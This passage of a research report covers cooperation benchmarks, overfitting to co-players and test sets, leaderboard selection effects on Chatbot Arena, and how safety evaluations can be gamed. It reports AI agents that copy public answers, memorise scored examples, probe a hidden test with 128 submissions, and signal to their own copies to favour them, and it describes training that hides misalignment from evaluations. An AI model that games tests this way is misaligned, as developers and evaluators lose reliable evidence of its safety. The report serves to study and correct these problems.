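| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% |
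| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2% |

(For the middle map, Lanctot and colleagues report a loss of 62.5%, but their averages give 61%.)

The swapped agents had the same training on the same map, so the loss must come from the change of partner. The loss was greater on larger maps, where agents see less of each other and have to rely more on what they expect the other to do. There was almost no loss in gathering and pathfind, presumably because the agents hardly needed to coordinate. Clean Up is probably more like laser tag, since an agent's harvest depends on whether others clean. But laser tag is a contest between two players, so a lower total there means only that they hit each other less often, not that they failed to cooperate.

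The researchers reduced the reward lost when partners were swapped by training each agent against a mixture of other agents instead of a single partner. On the largest map, this lowered the reward of pairs trained together from 20.15 to 18.72 but raised the reward of swapped pairs from 5.71 to 15.90. In a test that used only the original partners, the agents trained with a single partner would have scored higher, even though they did far worse with partners they had not trained with.

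### Private conventions in Hanabi

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains the problem with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever and get a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. An agent that practises with itself settles on one of the nine. Two such agents from separate training runs will match only one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. They would do much better with the 0.9 lever, the only one that both can single out without having met.

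Their method, other-play, finds this lever by shuffling labels during training. The agent practises with a copy of itself that sees the interchangeable parts of the game under different names. In symbols, it looks for the strategy π that maximises

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where J is the expected reward, π₁ and π₂ are the strategy's instructions for the two players, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged.

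Hu and colleagues tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players give hints about colours or numbers and try to play the cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. In Hanabi, the relabelling shuffles the five colours. For each training method, they trained 12 agents, using four network designs with three seeds each, and had every pair play 10,000 games.

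| Training method | Score with the partner from training | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play plus other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play plus an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play plus both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with familiar partners are within 0.16 of one another, while those with unfamiliar partners differ by almost 20 points, so an agent's score with familiar partners doesn't predict its score with unfamiliar ones. One self-play agent hinted at a particular colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but another agent took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

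Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two bots, without knowing how either worked. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with a leading self-play bot. On the same decks, the other-play bot did better in 15 of 20 comparisons, worse in three and equally well in two.

The self-play bot had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so cross-play among similar agents can greatly overstate how well an agent will do with people. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports a similar pattern in three-player Hanabi. Other-play agents scored 23.98 with their own copies, 17.36 with separately trained agents of the same kind and 12.18 with a bot that imitates human play. The same problem could arise in a contest whose organisers build all the co-players in the same way.

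### Cooking with people

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested agents with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps and serve the soup for 20 points. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens. They split the recordings into two sets and trained a program on each set to imitate human play. One imitator served as a practice partner, and the other appeared only in the test, much like a sealed co-player in a contest.

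Agents that had practised only with themselves or with other agents did very well together, but when paired with the unseen imitator, they struggled to match even a simple agent that copied human play. In one kitchen, a self-play agent had learned to use only the top pot, so it waited there while its partner filled the bottom one. An agent that had practised with the first imitator did much better.

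As a benchmark, Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent directly with the imitator used in the test, and this agent scored higher still. Both imitators came from the same kind of data, so most of the extra score probably reflects knowledge of one particular partner. A planning program was more sensitive to the difference between imitators. It did well with an exact model of its test partner but got stuck in loops with a model based on the other half of the data.

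The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one of three agents in all five kitchens. The agent that had practised with an imitator beat both others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulations. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people adapted to their partners, for example by keeping out of the way of an agent that always took the same route. Tests with co-players that can't adapt may therefore overstate how much an agent's rigid habits would hurt its performance with people.

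Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, argue that training with more varied partners often fails to make agents reliable with new ones. They instead block off some of a game's states during training, which exposes the agent to a wider range of poor partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes agents that practised with varied partners in varied kitchens. These agents outperformed earlier methods in cross-play and with imitations of human players, and the researchers also tested them with 73 people.

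### Language models with unfamiliar partners

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that even leading language models often fail to coordinate in very simple games, although they learn from the same kinds of text and can reason about what a stranger will do.

In one game, the first player sees a cat or a dog and the second has to guess which it is. The pair earns 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. The first player can turn a light on or leave it off as a free signal, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that the second player sees the animal. Either player can also stop the game for a small reward. If the players share a code for the light, they earn 10. Without a shared code the signal is useless, so the best choice is to remove the wall, which guarantees 5.

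Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat, so it coordinated well with itself. In one game with GPT-5.2, it identified the choice as arbitrary but used the light anyway, and GPT-5.2 interpreted the light as a dog. If a test paired each agent only with its own copies, an arbitrary code would score 10 points and the safe choice 5, even though the safe choice works better with a stranger.

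Models played worse when told that they were playing with an identical copy, even though this should have made a shared code easier to find. As first player, GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to only about 5%. The rest of the time, it now turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw, which gave its partner no information. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, almost always made the safe choice without the message, but with it they removed the wall only about half the time when they saw a dog.

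Hayler and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast on nine coordination tasks, and both had high failure rates on seven of them. Newer models are not consistently better. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2.

A short shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the agents to remove the wall consistently. It also reduced failures in six of the nine tasks for Grok 4.1 Fast and five for GPT-5.2. But it made the agents too cautious in tasks where they could have worked out a convention as they played.

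*For Your Eyes Only* (2026) tested whether separate instances of a model could understand each other's signals without shared memory. Instances of different models did worse together than instances of the same model. When Gemini 3.1 Pro sent the message, for example, gpt-oss-120b succeeded on 70% of 30 word pairs and Qwen 3.6 Plus on 53%. Instances of the same model succeeded on 100%, but only because the researchers had selected word pairs on which those instances succeeded. The difference therefore overstates how much changing partners reduces success.

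All the Concordia entries used the same language model, so the contest's cross-play final could not reveal difficulties of this kind between different models.

### Recognising one's own copies

Some teams design agents to treat copies of themselves differently from other agents. The best-known case is a 2004 tournament of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which programs play the dilemma against each opponent for many rounds. A team from the University of Southampton entered 60 programs, which began each match with a fixed sequence of about five to ten moves. If two of them recognised each other, one cooperated for the rest of the match while the other defected. They defected against outsiders. Southampton took the top three places, while many of its programs that had cooperated with a defecting partner finished near the bottom.

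With the usual payoffs, which the Melting Pot contest also used, each sacrifice gave the winner 5 points instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation but lowered the pair's total from 6 to 5.

Southampton needed many entries to do this. The Concordia rules banned multiple entries from one participant, but such a rule can't prevent signalling when a contest tests several copies of one submission. In the Melting Pot contest, agents could communicate only through their actions in the game, and several teams used those actions as signals.

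Trivedi and colleagues explain that the winning agents in Territory: Rooms began with a fixed sequence of turns and beam shots. They used the beam that claims walls, which doesn't hurt other players. If a neighbour didn't do the same, the agent treated it as an outsider. Each agent could usually see only four of the other eight players at the start, so when two agents first met later, both fired the beam again. The agents also treated any player that fired more than eight times as an outsider, because a copy of the agent would never need to greet more than eight others.

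The second-placed team's agents identified one another by colouring only the middle of the walls around them. In Clean Up, the team monkey_king had its agents line up by the river and count their copies at step 30. If there were three, one cleaned and two ate; if there were four or more, one cleaned, one cleaned when necessary and the rest ate. This is a sensible way to divide work, but the count also reveals which kind of test the agents are in, because three copies among seven players must be visitors.

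A small example shows how recognition can raise a score. Eight players each meet every other player once in a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. In resident mode, six players are focal agents and two are strangers, so each focal agent meets five copies of itself and two strangers. In visitor mode, a single focal agent meets seven strangers. The strangers always cooperate.

| Focal agent | Earns from a copy | Earns from a stranger | Resident score per meeting | Visitor score per meeting | Stranger earns from it |
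|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3 |
| Always defects | 1 | 5 | 2.14 | 5.00 | 0 |
| Cooperates only with copies | 3 | 5 | 3.57 | 5.00 | 0 |

The signal raises the defector's resident score from 2.14 to 3.57, above that of an agent that cooperates with everyone, although the defector treats strangers exactly as before. If the strangers responded to defection by defecting, the signalling agent would score only about 1 with each, and its resident score would fall to 2.43. Whether the tactic works therefore depends on which co-players the organisers choose.

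In the Melting Pot contest, MeltingTeam thought the ideal strategy in Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate with copies of its own agents and defect against everyone else. But its agents saw only images, and the team thought it too hard for them to tell the two groups apart, so it trained them simply to cooperate.

Smith and colleagues describe two Concordia agents that looked for copies of themselves in conversation. Sherlock changed its strategy depending on whether it found other Sherlock agents, while Secret AIgent tried to detect clones so that they could cooperate. They came 23rd and 20th of 26, respectively, on the held-out scenarios. Detection didn't guarantee a good result, but the rankings don't show whether it helped, because no one reports a test of either agent without it.

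Testing with new co-players doesn't reveal this tactic, because the copies can still recognise one another. Organisers could detect it with a variation on the partner-swapping experiment, replacing some of the focal agents with another version from the same team that plays equally well but doesn't give the signal. If the remaining agents then treat that version as a stranger, their cooperation depended on recognising copies.

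### An experiment on the number of submissions

None of the experiments above varies how many scores a developer receives. The agents in the partner-swapping experiments fitted to each other over many training episodes, with rewards throughout, whereas a contest team may see only a few dozen average scores. Copies of an agent can recognise one another without a leaderboard. These results show that agents fit to particular co-players and that this can hurt their performance, but they don't show that leaderboard feedback causes the fitting.

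To test that, researchers could give similar developers different numbers of scored submissions:

1. Build 24 types of co-player for one game by the same procedure, with one scenario for each type.
2. For each developer, choose 12 types at random to provide feedback and seal the other 12. A new random choice for each developer keeps one unlucky division from affecting everyone.
3. Allow each developer 5, 20 or 100 scored submissions, with the same public scenarios, time and computing power.
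4. Run each developer's first and final submissions on both sets of scenarios.

If F is the average score on the feedback scenarios and S the average on the sealed ones, then

inflation = (F_final − F_first) − (S_final − S_first)

If a developer's score rises from 0.50 to 0.70 on the feedback scenarios but only from 0.50 to 0.62 on the sealed ones, about 0.12 of the gain is real improvement and the other 0.08 is inflation.

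Results for different submission allowances would also help show how the inflation arises. The table again assumes a standard deviation of 0.1 across one developer's similar versions. It compares the inflation from picking the luckiest of several equally good versions with inflation that starts at the same level but grows as the square root of the number of submissions, as in the worst case for adaptive entrants.

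| Scored submissions | Luck alone | Square-root growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

With the standard error of 0.06 calculated earlier for one team, about a dozen developers with the same submission allowance would usually be enough to detect an average inflation of 0.05. Detecting a difference in inflation between developers allowed 20 submissions and developers allowed 100 would take about ten per group if inflation followed the square-root pattern. If luck were the only cause, the difference would be so small that each group would need about 150.

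AI research agents could act as the developers, which would make this many repetitions practical. Researchers would still need some human teams, because people may use scores differently than agents do.

Another group of developers could receive 20 scores, each from a new set of co-players, so that they couldn't fit their agents to a fixed set. If their agents did better on the sealed scenarios than those of developers who saw 20 scores from the same set, reusing the set would have hindered real progress as well as inflating scores.

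The sealed co-players should differ from the feedback ones by varying amounts. In Clean Up, for example, researchers could test an agent that had received feedback from a turn-taker with a period of 170 steps in three ways:

- with turn-takers that have other periods
- with kinds of co-player that gave no feedback
- with other developers' agents

If the agent's gain disappeared at the first step, the agent had probably fitted the number 170. If the gain lasted until the second step, the agent had learned something about turn-taking that didn't extend to other behaviour. The researchers should also record the co-players' returns to check for metric exploitation.

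A real contest could run a simpler version in which every team has the same submission limit. For each team, the organisers would separately pick 12 of the hidden scenarios at random to give feedback on, then compare the team's final scores on those 12 with its final scores on the rest. Averaged over many teams, the difference would show whether feedback had inflated scores. It would not show how inflation depends on the number of submissions, because teams that submit more often may also be more skilled or have more time.

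## Language-model leaderboards and automated submission

Companies that build language models also score many versions before deciding which to release. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known public leaderboard for these models, developers could test dozens of versions privately and publish only the best result. Selecting the best result inflates scores through luck, though probably by less than critics first estimated. AI agents can now submit, revise and resubmit on their own. In experiments on large hidden tests, they overfitted very little as long as they received only scores.

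### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena (now Arena) ranks models by public vote. A user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user picks the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings on an Elo-like scale.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* audited about two million of these comparisons, involving 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. The researchers found that developers could test several unreleased versions at once and withdraw any they didn't want to publish. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google tested ten in the first three months of that year, and academic laboratories tested none. The researchers could count the versions but not see their scores, so the audit doesn't show how much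 any developer gained.

To find out how much luck matters, the researchers submitted the same model twice. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. Both had done well in the company's own tests, but at least part of the gap probably reflects a real difference between them.

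In the researchers' simulation, the best of 20 versions scored about 50 points above the average version. The simulated versions differed in quality, so that gap includes real improvement as well as luck. One summary in the paper gives an older figure of about 100 points for ten versions.

For evenly matched models, the standard error of a rating after N votes is about 347/√N points. The table multiplies this by c(k), the best-of-k multiplier, to estimate roughly how much luck alone would add if all the versions were equally good.

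| Votes per version | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

For luck alone to add 50 points with 20 versions, each version would need to have only about 170 votes.

### The operators' reply and the rules since

In a published reply, Arena objected that the spread of scores in the original simulation was arbitrary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Arena also argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. This is a fair answer for the part of the gain that reflects real differences between versions.

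A small gain in score can matter because the leading models are so close. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-ranked model beat the 20th in only 58% of comparisons. On the usual Elo scale, that is a difference of 56 points, or about three points per place. A 13-point gain from luck would move a model up about four places.

Arena's other argument was that the bias fades as new votes arrive. If a model's first 3,000 votes made its rating 13 points too high, another 9,000 would reduce the error to about three points. The error shrinks because the new votes come from new users and new prompts, whereas extra episodes of a cooperation scenario use the same co-players.

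The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was fair. The researchers described it as an undisclosed privilege for a few companies. Arena pointed to a policy it had published in March 2024 and said that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed.

Arena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, apply to any model that Arena tested anonymously before release, even if the developer tested only one, but they require only "enough" fresh votes. A developer that wants a score listed before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

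*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended publishing every score permanently and limiting each developer to a small number of private versions, such as three at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows several private versions, and Arena shares their results only with the developer.

Publishing every score would not solve the whole problem, because a developer could still enter near-identical models and advertise the one that ranked highest. Hays and colleagues prove that this can benefit the developer under Arena's ranking method even if all users share the same preferences. They propose that developers rank their own models. If the votes contradicted a developer's ranking, all the models concerned would receive the lowest of their scores.

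Suppose a developer submits two identical models, A and B, and ranks A first. If A scores 1069 and B scores 1052, both keep their scores. If A scores 1052 and B scores 1069, both receive 1052. The developer's best score is always A's score, so submitting B doesn't give the developer a second chance at a higher one. Adding B can still change other models' ratings slightly, but the proof shows that a developer can gain only a limited amount that way. The researchers tested the method in simulations based on Arena data, not on the live leaderboard.

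### Choosing what to publish and tuning on feedback

A company that finishes 27 versions of a model before seeing any scores can use the scores only to choose which version to publish. If it studies the first version's results before building the second, it can also use them to change the model. Both practices favour versions that scored well by luck, but tuning models to earlier results can inflate scores much faster, as adaptive submissions to a contest can.

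The two also need different corrections. For a fixed set, an outsider mainly needs to know how many versions there were and how similar their scores would be. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden versions there could be before a published lead stopped being statistically significant. In their examples, 27 similar versions require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

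How similar the versions are depends on how the leaderboard calculates its score. Yang and Chen examined a family of closely related models on two tests, one of 14,042 general-knowledge questions and one of 1,319 mathematics problems. The models' results had a correlation of 0.90 when all the questions were pooled. But the leaderboard gave the two tests equal weight, so chance in the smaller test caused 91% of the variance in the overall score, and the correlation between overall scores was only 0.46. When they treated whole subjects in the general-knowledge test, instead of single questions, as the unit of random variation, the correlation between overall scores rose to 0.92.

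Cooperation contests that average over games have the same property. If one game has three scenarios and another has nine, and scores vary equally between scenarios in both, luck in the smaller game contributes three times as much variance to the overall score. To measure how similar a team's versions are, organisers should therefore compare them on the score that decides the ranking.

Yang and Chen also checked 394 claims that a model on an older leaderboard was better than the one ranked just below it. Only three were statistically significant, even before correcting for hidden versions. Their method doesn't cover versions that a developer built using feedback from the benchmark, and they suggest that leaderboard operators ask developers for both the number of versions and a record of how they settled on that set beforehand.

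Tuning can also fit a model to the kinds of prompts a leaderboard attracts. Arena shares users' conversations with the developers whose models it tests, so developers that test more private versions receive more conversations. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received about 30%. To test the effect of this data, the researchers trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data. They measured how often each version beat the same rival model on 500 difficult Arena prompts, and how accurately it answered MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

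| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena prompts | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena objected that the result is weak evidence about the live leaderboard, because a language model judged these answers instead of human voters and the 500 prompts never change. The experiment still suggests that a model can learn to do better on Arena without improving elsewhere. New votes from the same kinds of users would not reveal this, because the advantage extends to their new prompts.

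### A contest with known and unseen tasks

*NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (Saroufim, Perlitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which teams adapted an existing language model within 24 hours on a single graphics processor. There were separate tracks for two processors, the 4090 and the A100. The organisers published the tasks for the open stage at the start and revealed those for the closed stage only after submissions had ended. The closed stage counted for two thirds of the final score.

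Teams could evaluate their models on the open tasks themselves or use an automated service, which ran some of the tasks for them more than 700 times. *Birbal* (2024), an account by one of the winning teams, reports that each team could submit only three final entries per track. That limit did not restrict practice on the open tasks.

Open-stage scores hardly predicted closed-stage scores, with a correlation of −0.08 in the 4090 track and 0.18 in the A100 track. Some entries did no better than chance on some closed tasks, and the winners did not have the highest open-stage scores.

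Saroufim and colleagues call this significant overfitting in their summary, but in their analysis they acknowledge that the open and closed tasks may simply have tested different skills. The overall winner came first in only one of the eight tasks they compared, so rankings varied widely between tasks anyway.

The small number of teams also limits what the correlations can show. *The nextAI Solution to the NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge* (2026), by a team that used an A100, reports that 17 of 33 teams reached the closed stage. If the correlation of 0.18 comes from 17 teams, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.6. Comparing only the better half of the teams would lower the correlation, because their open scores would be closer together. The nextAI team fell from 7th to 11th, which it attributes partly to missing values in some closed-stage results.

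The contest gives good evidence that success on the open tasks did not guarantee success on the closed ones. To identify the reason, the organisers would have needed new questions from the open tasks. If an entry scored 0.70 on the known questions but 0.55 on new ones from the same tasks, it had probably been fitted to the known questions. If it scored 0.69 on the new questions but only 0.40 on the closed tasks, a better explanation would be that the closed tasks required different skills. In either case, most of the fitting would be to public material, because no team received scores on the closed tasks before submitting.

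### AI agents that search for a better score

*MLE-bench* (2024) tests AI agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions. An agent writes and trains models, compares them on validation data (data set aside for this purpose), and submits one for a final test. The paper reports that OpenAI's o1-preview earned a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt and in 34.1% when the best of eight attempts counted. Achieving the second figure in practice would require picking out the successful attempt, which an agent can't reliably do without the test results.

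*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) studied how much agents lose by choosing the wrong model. A follow-up, *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026), reported that choosing the final model by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of this gain comes from picking models that were partly lucky on the test, so it does not directly measure overfitting.

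Earlier agents often measured their own progress on data splits that changed from one model to the next. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected that the resulting noise, more than overfitting, was misleading them. They made three changes:

- They fixed one split of the data for the whole search.
- They ran the evaluation outside the agent's control and returned only the score.
- They used one hidden set to guide the search and another to choose the final model.

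They then ran agents with and without these changes on 30 of the competitions. The table shows the average percentage of human entrants that the agents outranked.

| Hours of search | Agents measured their own progress | Fixed, hidden evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43.4 | 59.9 |
| 24 | 56.8 | 71.8 |
| 72 | 56.3 | 76.0 |

(In the text, Hambardzumyan and colleagues give slightly smaller gains of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72.)

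Agents that measured their own progress stopped improving after the first day, while the others continued. Choosing the final model by test score would have added about four points. The results were similar whether the researchers chose the final model using the set that had guided the search or the one that had not. If the agents had badly overfitted the first set, choosing with the second should have produced much better results. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from consistent, independent scoring.

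Bertran and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Claude agents on eight data sets. The agents received only scores, for up to several hundred versions, and their validation results stayed close to their results on unseen data. They did at least as well when told only whether each submission had beaten the previous best. After up to 50 submissions with this feedback, the gap between validation and unseen results was at most 1.9 percentage points on the five classification tasks.

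Each of these validation sets had at least 5,000 examples. For 5,000 examples, the researchers' general formula caps the error at 2.4 to 4.7 percentage points, depending on how many times the agent has beaten its previous best. With only 12 scenarios, as calculated earlier, yes-or-no feedback gives almost no guarantee about the error.

The agents overfit when they had direct access to the validation examples and were told to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 points where an agent set a new record, its validation result was more than 10% better than its result on unseen data. To detect this, the researchers described the agent's method in at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words) and asked a new agent to rebuild the model without the validation data. In all 38 cases, the rebuilt model failed to match the original, but it failed in only six of the other 64.

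This check might miss overfitting in a cooperation contest. In the earlier Clean Up example, the agent's whole advantage came from switching between eating and cleaning every 170 steps. A short description could easily include that number, so the rebuilt agent would have the same advantage on the old scenarios. Organisers would still need sealed scenarios to expose the overfitting.

An agent can also tune a model to a hidden test using only its scores. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was building detectors for network attacks. It wrote a program that submitted one threshold after another to the scoring service and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the hidden test. The records show 128 submissions. Without a second hidden test, nobody can tell how much of the final score came from this tuning, but the case shows how easily an agent can use up a generous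 submission limit.

### Leaked answers and reused scores

A model can also score too highly because its training data included the test questions or their answers. This requires no feedback, so it can happen to a model that its developer submits only once. Keeping the questions secret or writing new ones prevents it. But Xu and colleagues point out that secrecy doesn't remove the luck in a winning score, which comes from the small number of questions. They split each of 14 benchmarks in half many times, chose a leader on one half and scored it again on the other. On average, the leader's score was off by 2.38 percentage points, and their statistical correction reduced this error to 0.73 points.

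Scores can also gradually reveal information about secret questions. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, a contest on abstract puzzles. By 2024, its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting. If all the entries had been equally good and independent, luck could have raised the best score by up to 19 percentage points. The true figure is probably much lower, because real entries differ in quality and often resemble one another.

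Agents that can see the answers may copy them. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated user saw only the agent's score on a public file that included the answers, and repeatedly pressed the agent to raise it. Across 34 tasks and 13 agents, there were 403 runs in which an agent raised the public score by a shortcut that didn't improve results on hidden data. Most of these agents copied the public answers or trained on them. More capable models did so more often. Telling agents not to use the answers mostly stopped it.

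In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), one of two agents memorised the examples it was scored on, but stopped doing so when it was told in its instructions that it would also be tested on unseen examples. Agents in a cooperation contest may respond to similar instructions, but organisers can't rely on every team to give them. Limits on file access would be more dependable, but they wouldn't remove what a language model learned in training, which could include the published code of Melting Pot's co-players.

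### Repeated entries on game leaderboards

Kaggle's Game Arena ranks language models by having them all play one another. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* announced that every pair would play more than a hundred matches. This makes each pairing's result fairly precise, but it doesn't show how a model would do against new opponents.

Other contests limit entries by time. In 2026, Pokémon ran a Kaggle contest for agents that play its trading card game. Each team could submit five agents a day for about two months, or roughly 310 in all, and a live leaderboard rated them through continuous matches with other entries. A 2026 IEEE Conference on Games contest in Codenames, a word game for teams, had one deadline for a test submission and another a week later for the final version, according to CoG 2026. The Codenames schedule leaves much less room for tuning than the Pokémon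 one.

When ratings come from matches between entries, extra entries can also change how the others rank. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) tested this on Arena data and found that developers could move models substantially up or down the rankings by choosing which other models to enter. A limit on total submissions may not prevent this if a team can keep many agents active at once.

DuelLab, a small independent site that tests models on games whose rules it keeps secret, groups a model's dated entries and shows their average, highest and lowest scores. When a developer enters more copies of an equally good model, the highest score tends to rise but the average doesn't.

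## Running a cooperation benchmark that can support a safety claim

A developer might cite a benchmark score as evidence that its agent cooperates safely with unfamiliar agents. The score supports this claim only if the developer didn't use the test to choose or tune the agent, and if the test also measures what happens to the other players. Sealed scenarios can keep the test out of development with moderate effort, but they don't ensure that it measures the other players' outcomes.

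### What the score has to show

Each part of the claim needs its own evidence:

- "Its agent" means the version that the developer releases. A score for an earlier version, or for the same model with different scaffolding, is weaker evidence.
- "Unfamiliar agents" means co-players that gave the developer no feedback. The organisers also need to state what range of co-players they drew from, because a score with their own free riders and reciprocators may not carry over to agents that other companies build.
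- "Cooperates" means that the other players benefit too, as the Melting Pot organisers intended.
- "Safely" means that the agent rarely does serious harm. An agent with a high average might cooperate well in nine scenarios out of ten and ruin its co-players in the tenth.

The number of scenarios limits what a test can show about rare harm. If an agent does serious harm in a share p of all possible scenarios, its chance of doing none in n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 30 scenarios, this chance is at least 5% for any p up to 9.5%, so an agent with a perfect record could still do serious harm in almost one scenario in ten. Bringing that limit below 1% takes 299 scenarios without serious harm. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends averages for measuring typical performance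 but worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

Some skills that raise a cooperation score can also be dangerous. Trivedi and colleagues point out that an agent that can make credible promises may also be able to make credible threats. In the Concordia contest, Smith and colleagues found that skill at persuasion was the main difference between the best agents and the baseline. A persuasive agent can talk others into a fair agreement or a bad one. A safety claim therefore depends on the agent's tendencies as well as its abilities.

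Current guidance offers little help with such tendencies, which evaluators call propensities. The International Network's guide excludes them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state which claim a test supports, and covers claims about a model's capabilities, the strength of its safeguards and comparisons between models. It leaves open how outside evaluators should test for propensities.

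### Testing one version after another

A company that runs the same safety evaluation on successive versions of a model is making repeated submissions, even without a public leaderboard. Suppose the evaluation has 30 scenarios, and every version does harm in 10% of all possible scenarios. A single version has a 4% chance of passing all 30. If the company tests 20 versions that fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is 58%, although that version is no safer than the rest. Successive versions usually resemble one another, so the real chance would be lower, but still above 4%.

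nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on the Alignment Forum, raised this concern about Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models. The report described running the same evaluations on many snapshots of a model during training. nostalgebraist argued that the released version might be a "lucky roll" that passed these particular tests while still tending to fail similar ones.

Two of the report's co-authors replied. One acknowledged that the company had not kept training and testing completely separate, because it had not set aside any evaluations until the end. But this co-author was not concerned, and said the company had considered which evaluations influenced training and given more weight to the others. The other wrote that the team had not tried very hard to make the model pass, and that rather than tune a model to a fixed set of tests, Anthropic would be more likely to keep improving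 it until the company's best red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) stopped working, which would lead to the same problem later.

Anthropic has since published evidence that a safety test can lose its value in this way. Its researchers trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its misalignment evaluations. The model then misbehaved less in that evaluation but did no better on held-out measures. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Training on similar dilemmas is a stronger intervention than choosing among snapshots by their scores, and is closer to fitting public scenarios than to adaptive overfitting. But the result shows why a company needs a test it hasn't used to improve the model.

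Companies' published documents vary in how clearly they describe this separation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) describes it most clearly. Evaluators outside the development team ran "assurance evaluations" to inform the release decision. They gave the developers high-level findings but withheld the prompts to prevent overfitting. Six months later, the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) described tests throughout training and red-teaming by outside specialists, but did not repeat the statement about withheld prompts. The company may have continued the practice without mentioning it.

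Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results from the final snapshots unless it notes otherwise. This connects the scores to the released model, but doesn't by itself show how many earlier snapshots took the same tests. Anthropic has addressed this issue elsewhere, in an appendix to its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) on how early alignment evaluations influenced training, and in another document's section on the risk of "Goodharting", which means that a measure becomes less informative once people aim for it.

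Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to get the best performance from a model. The International Network's guide says they should make these adjustments on one set of test items and report results from another. As a starting point, it suggests setting aside two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. It calls failing to separate the sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. The same reasoning applies to developers who adjust the model itself.

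### Keeping the final test out of development

Sealed scenarios are the strongest protection against adaptive overfitting, but they don't help anyone improve an agent during the contest. Outsiders also can't check them for mistakes like those in the Melting Pot final. Organisers can publish the scenarios afterwards, but then they need new ones for the next contest.

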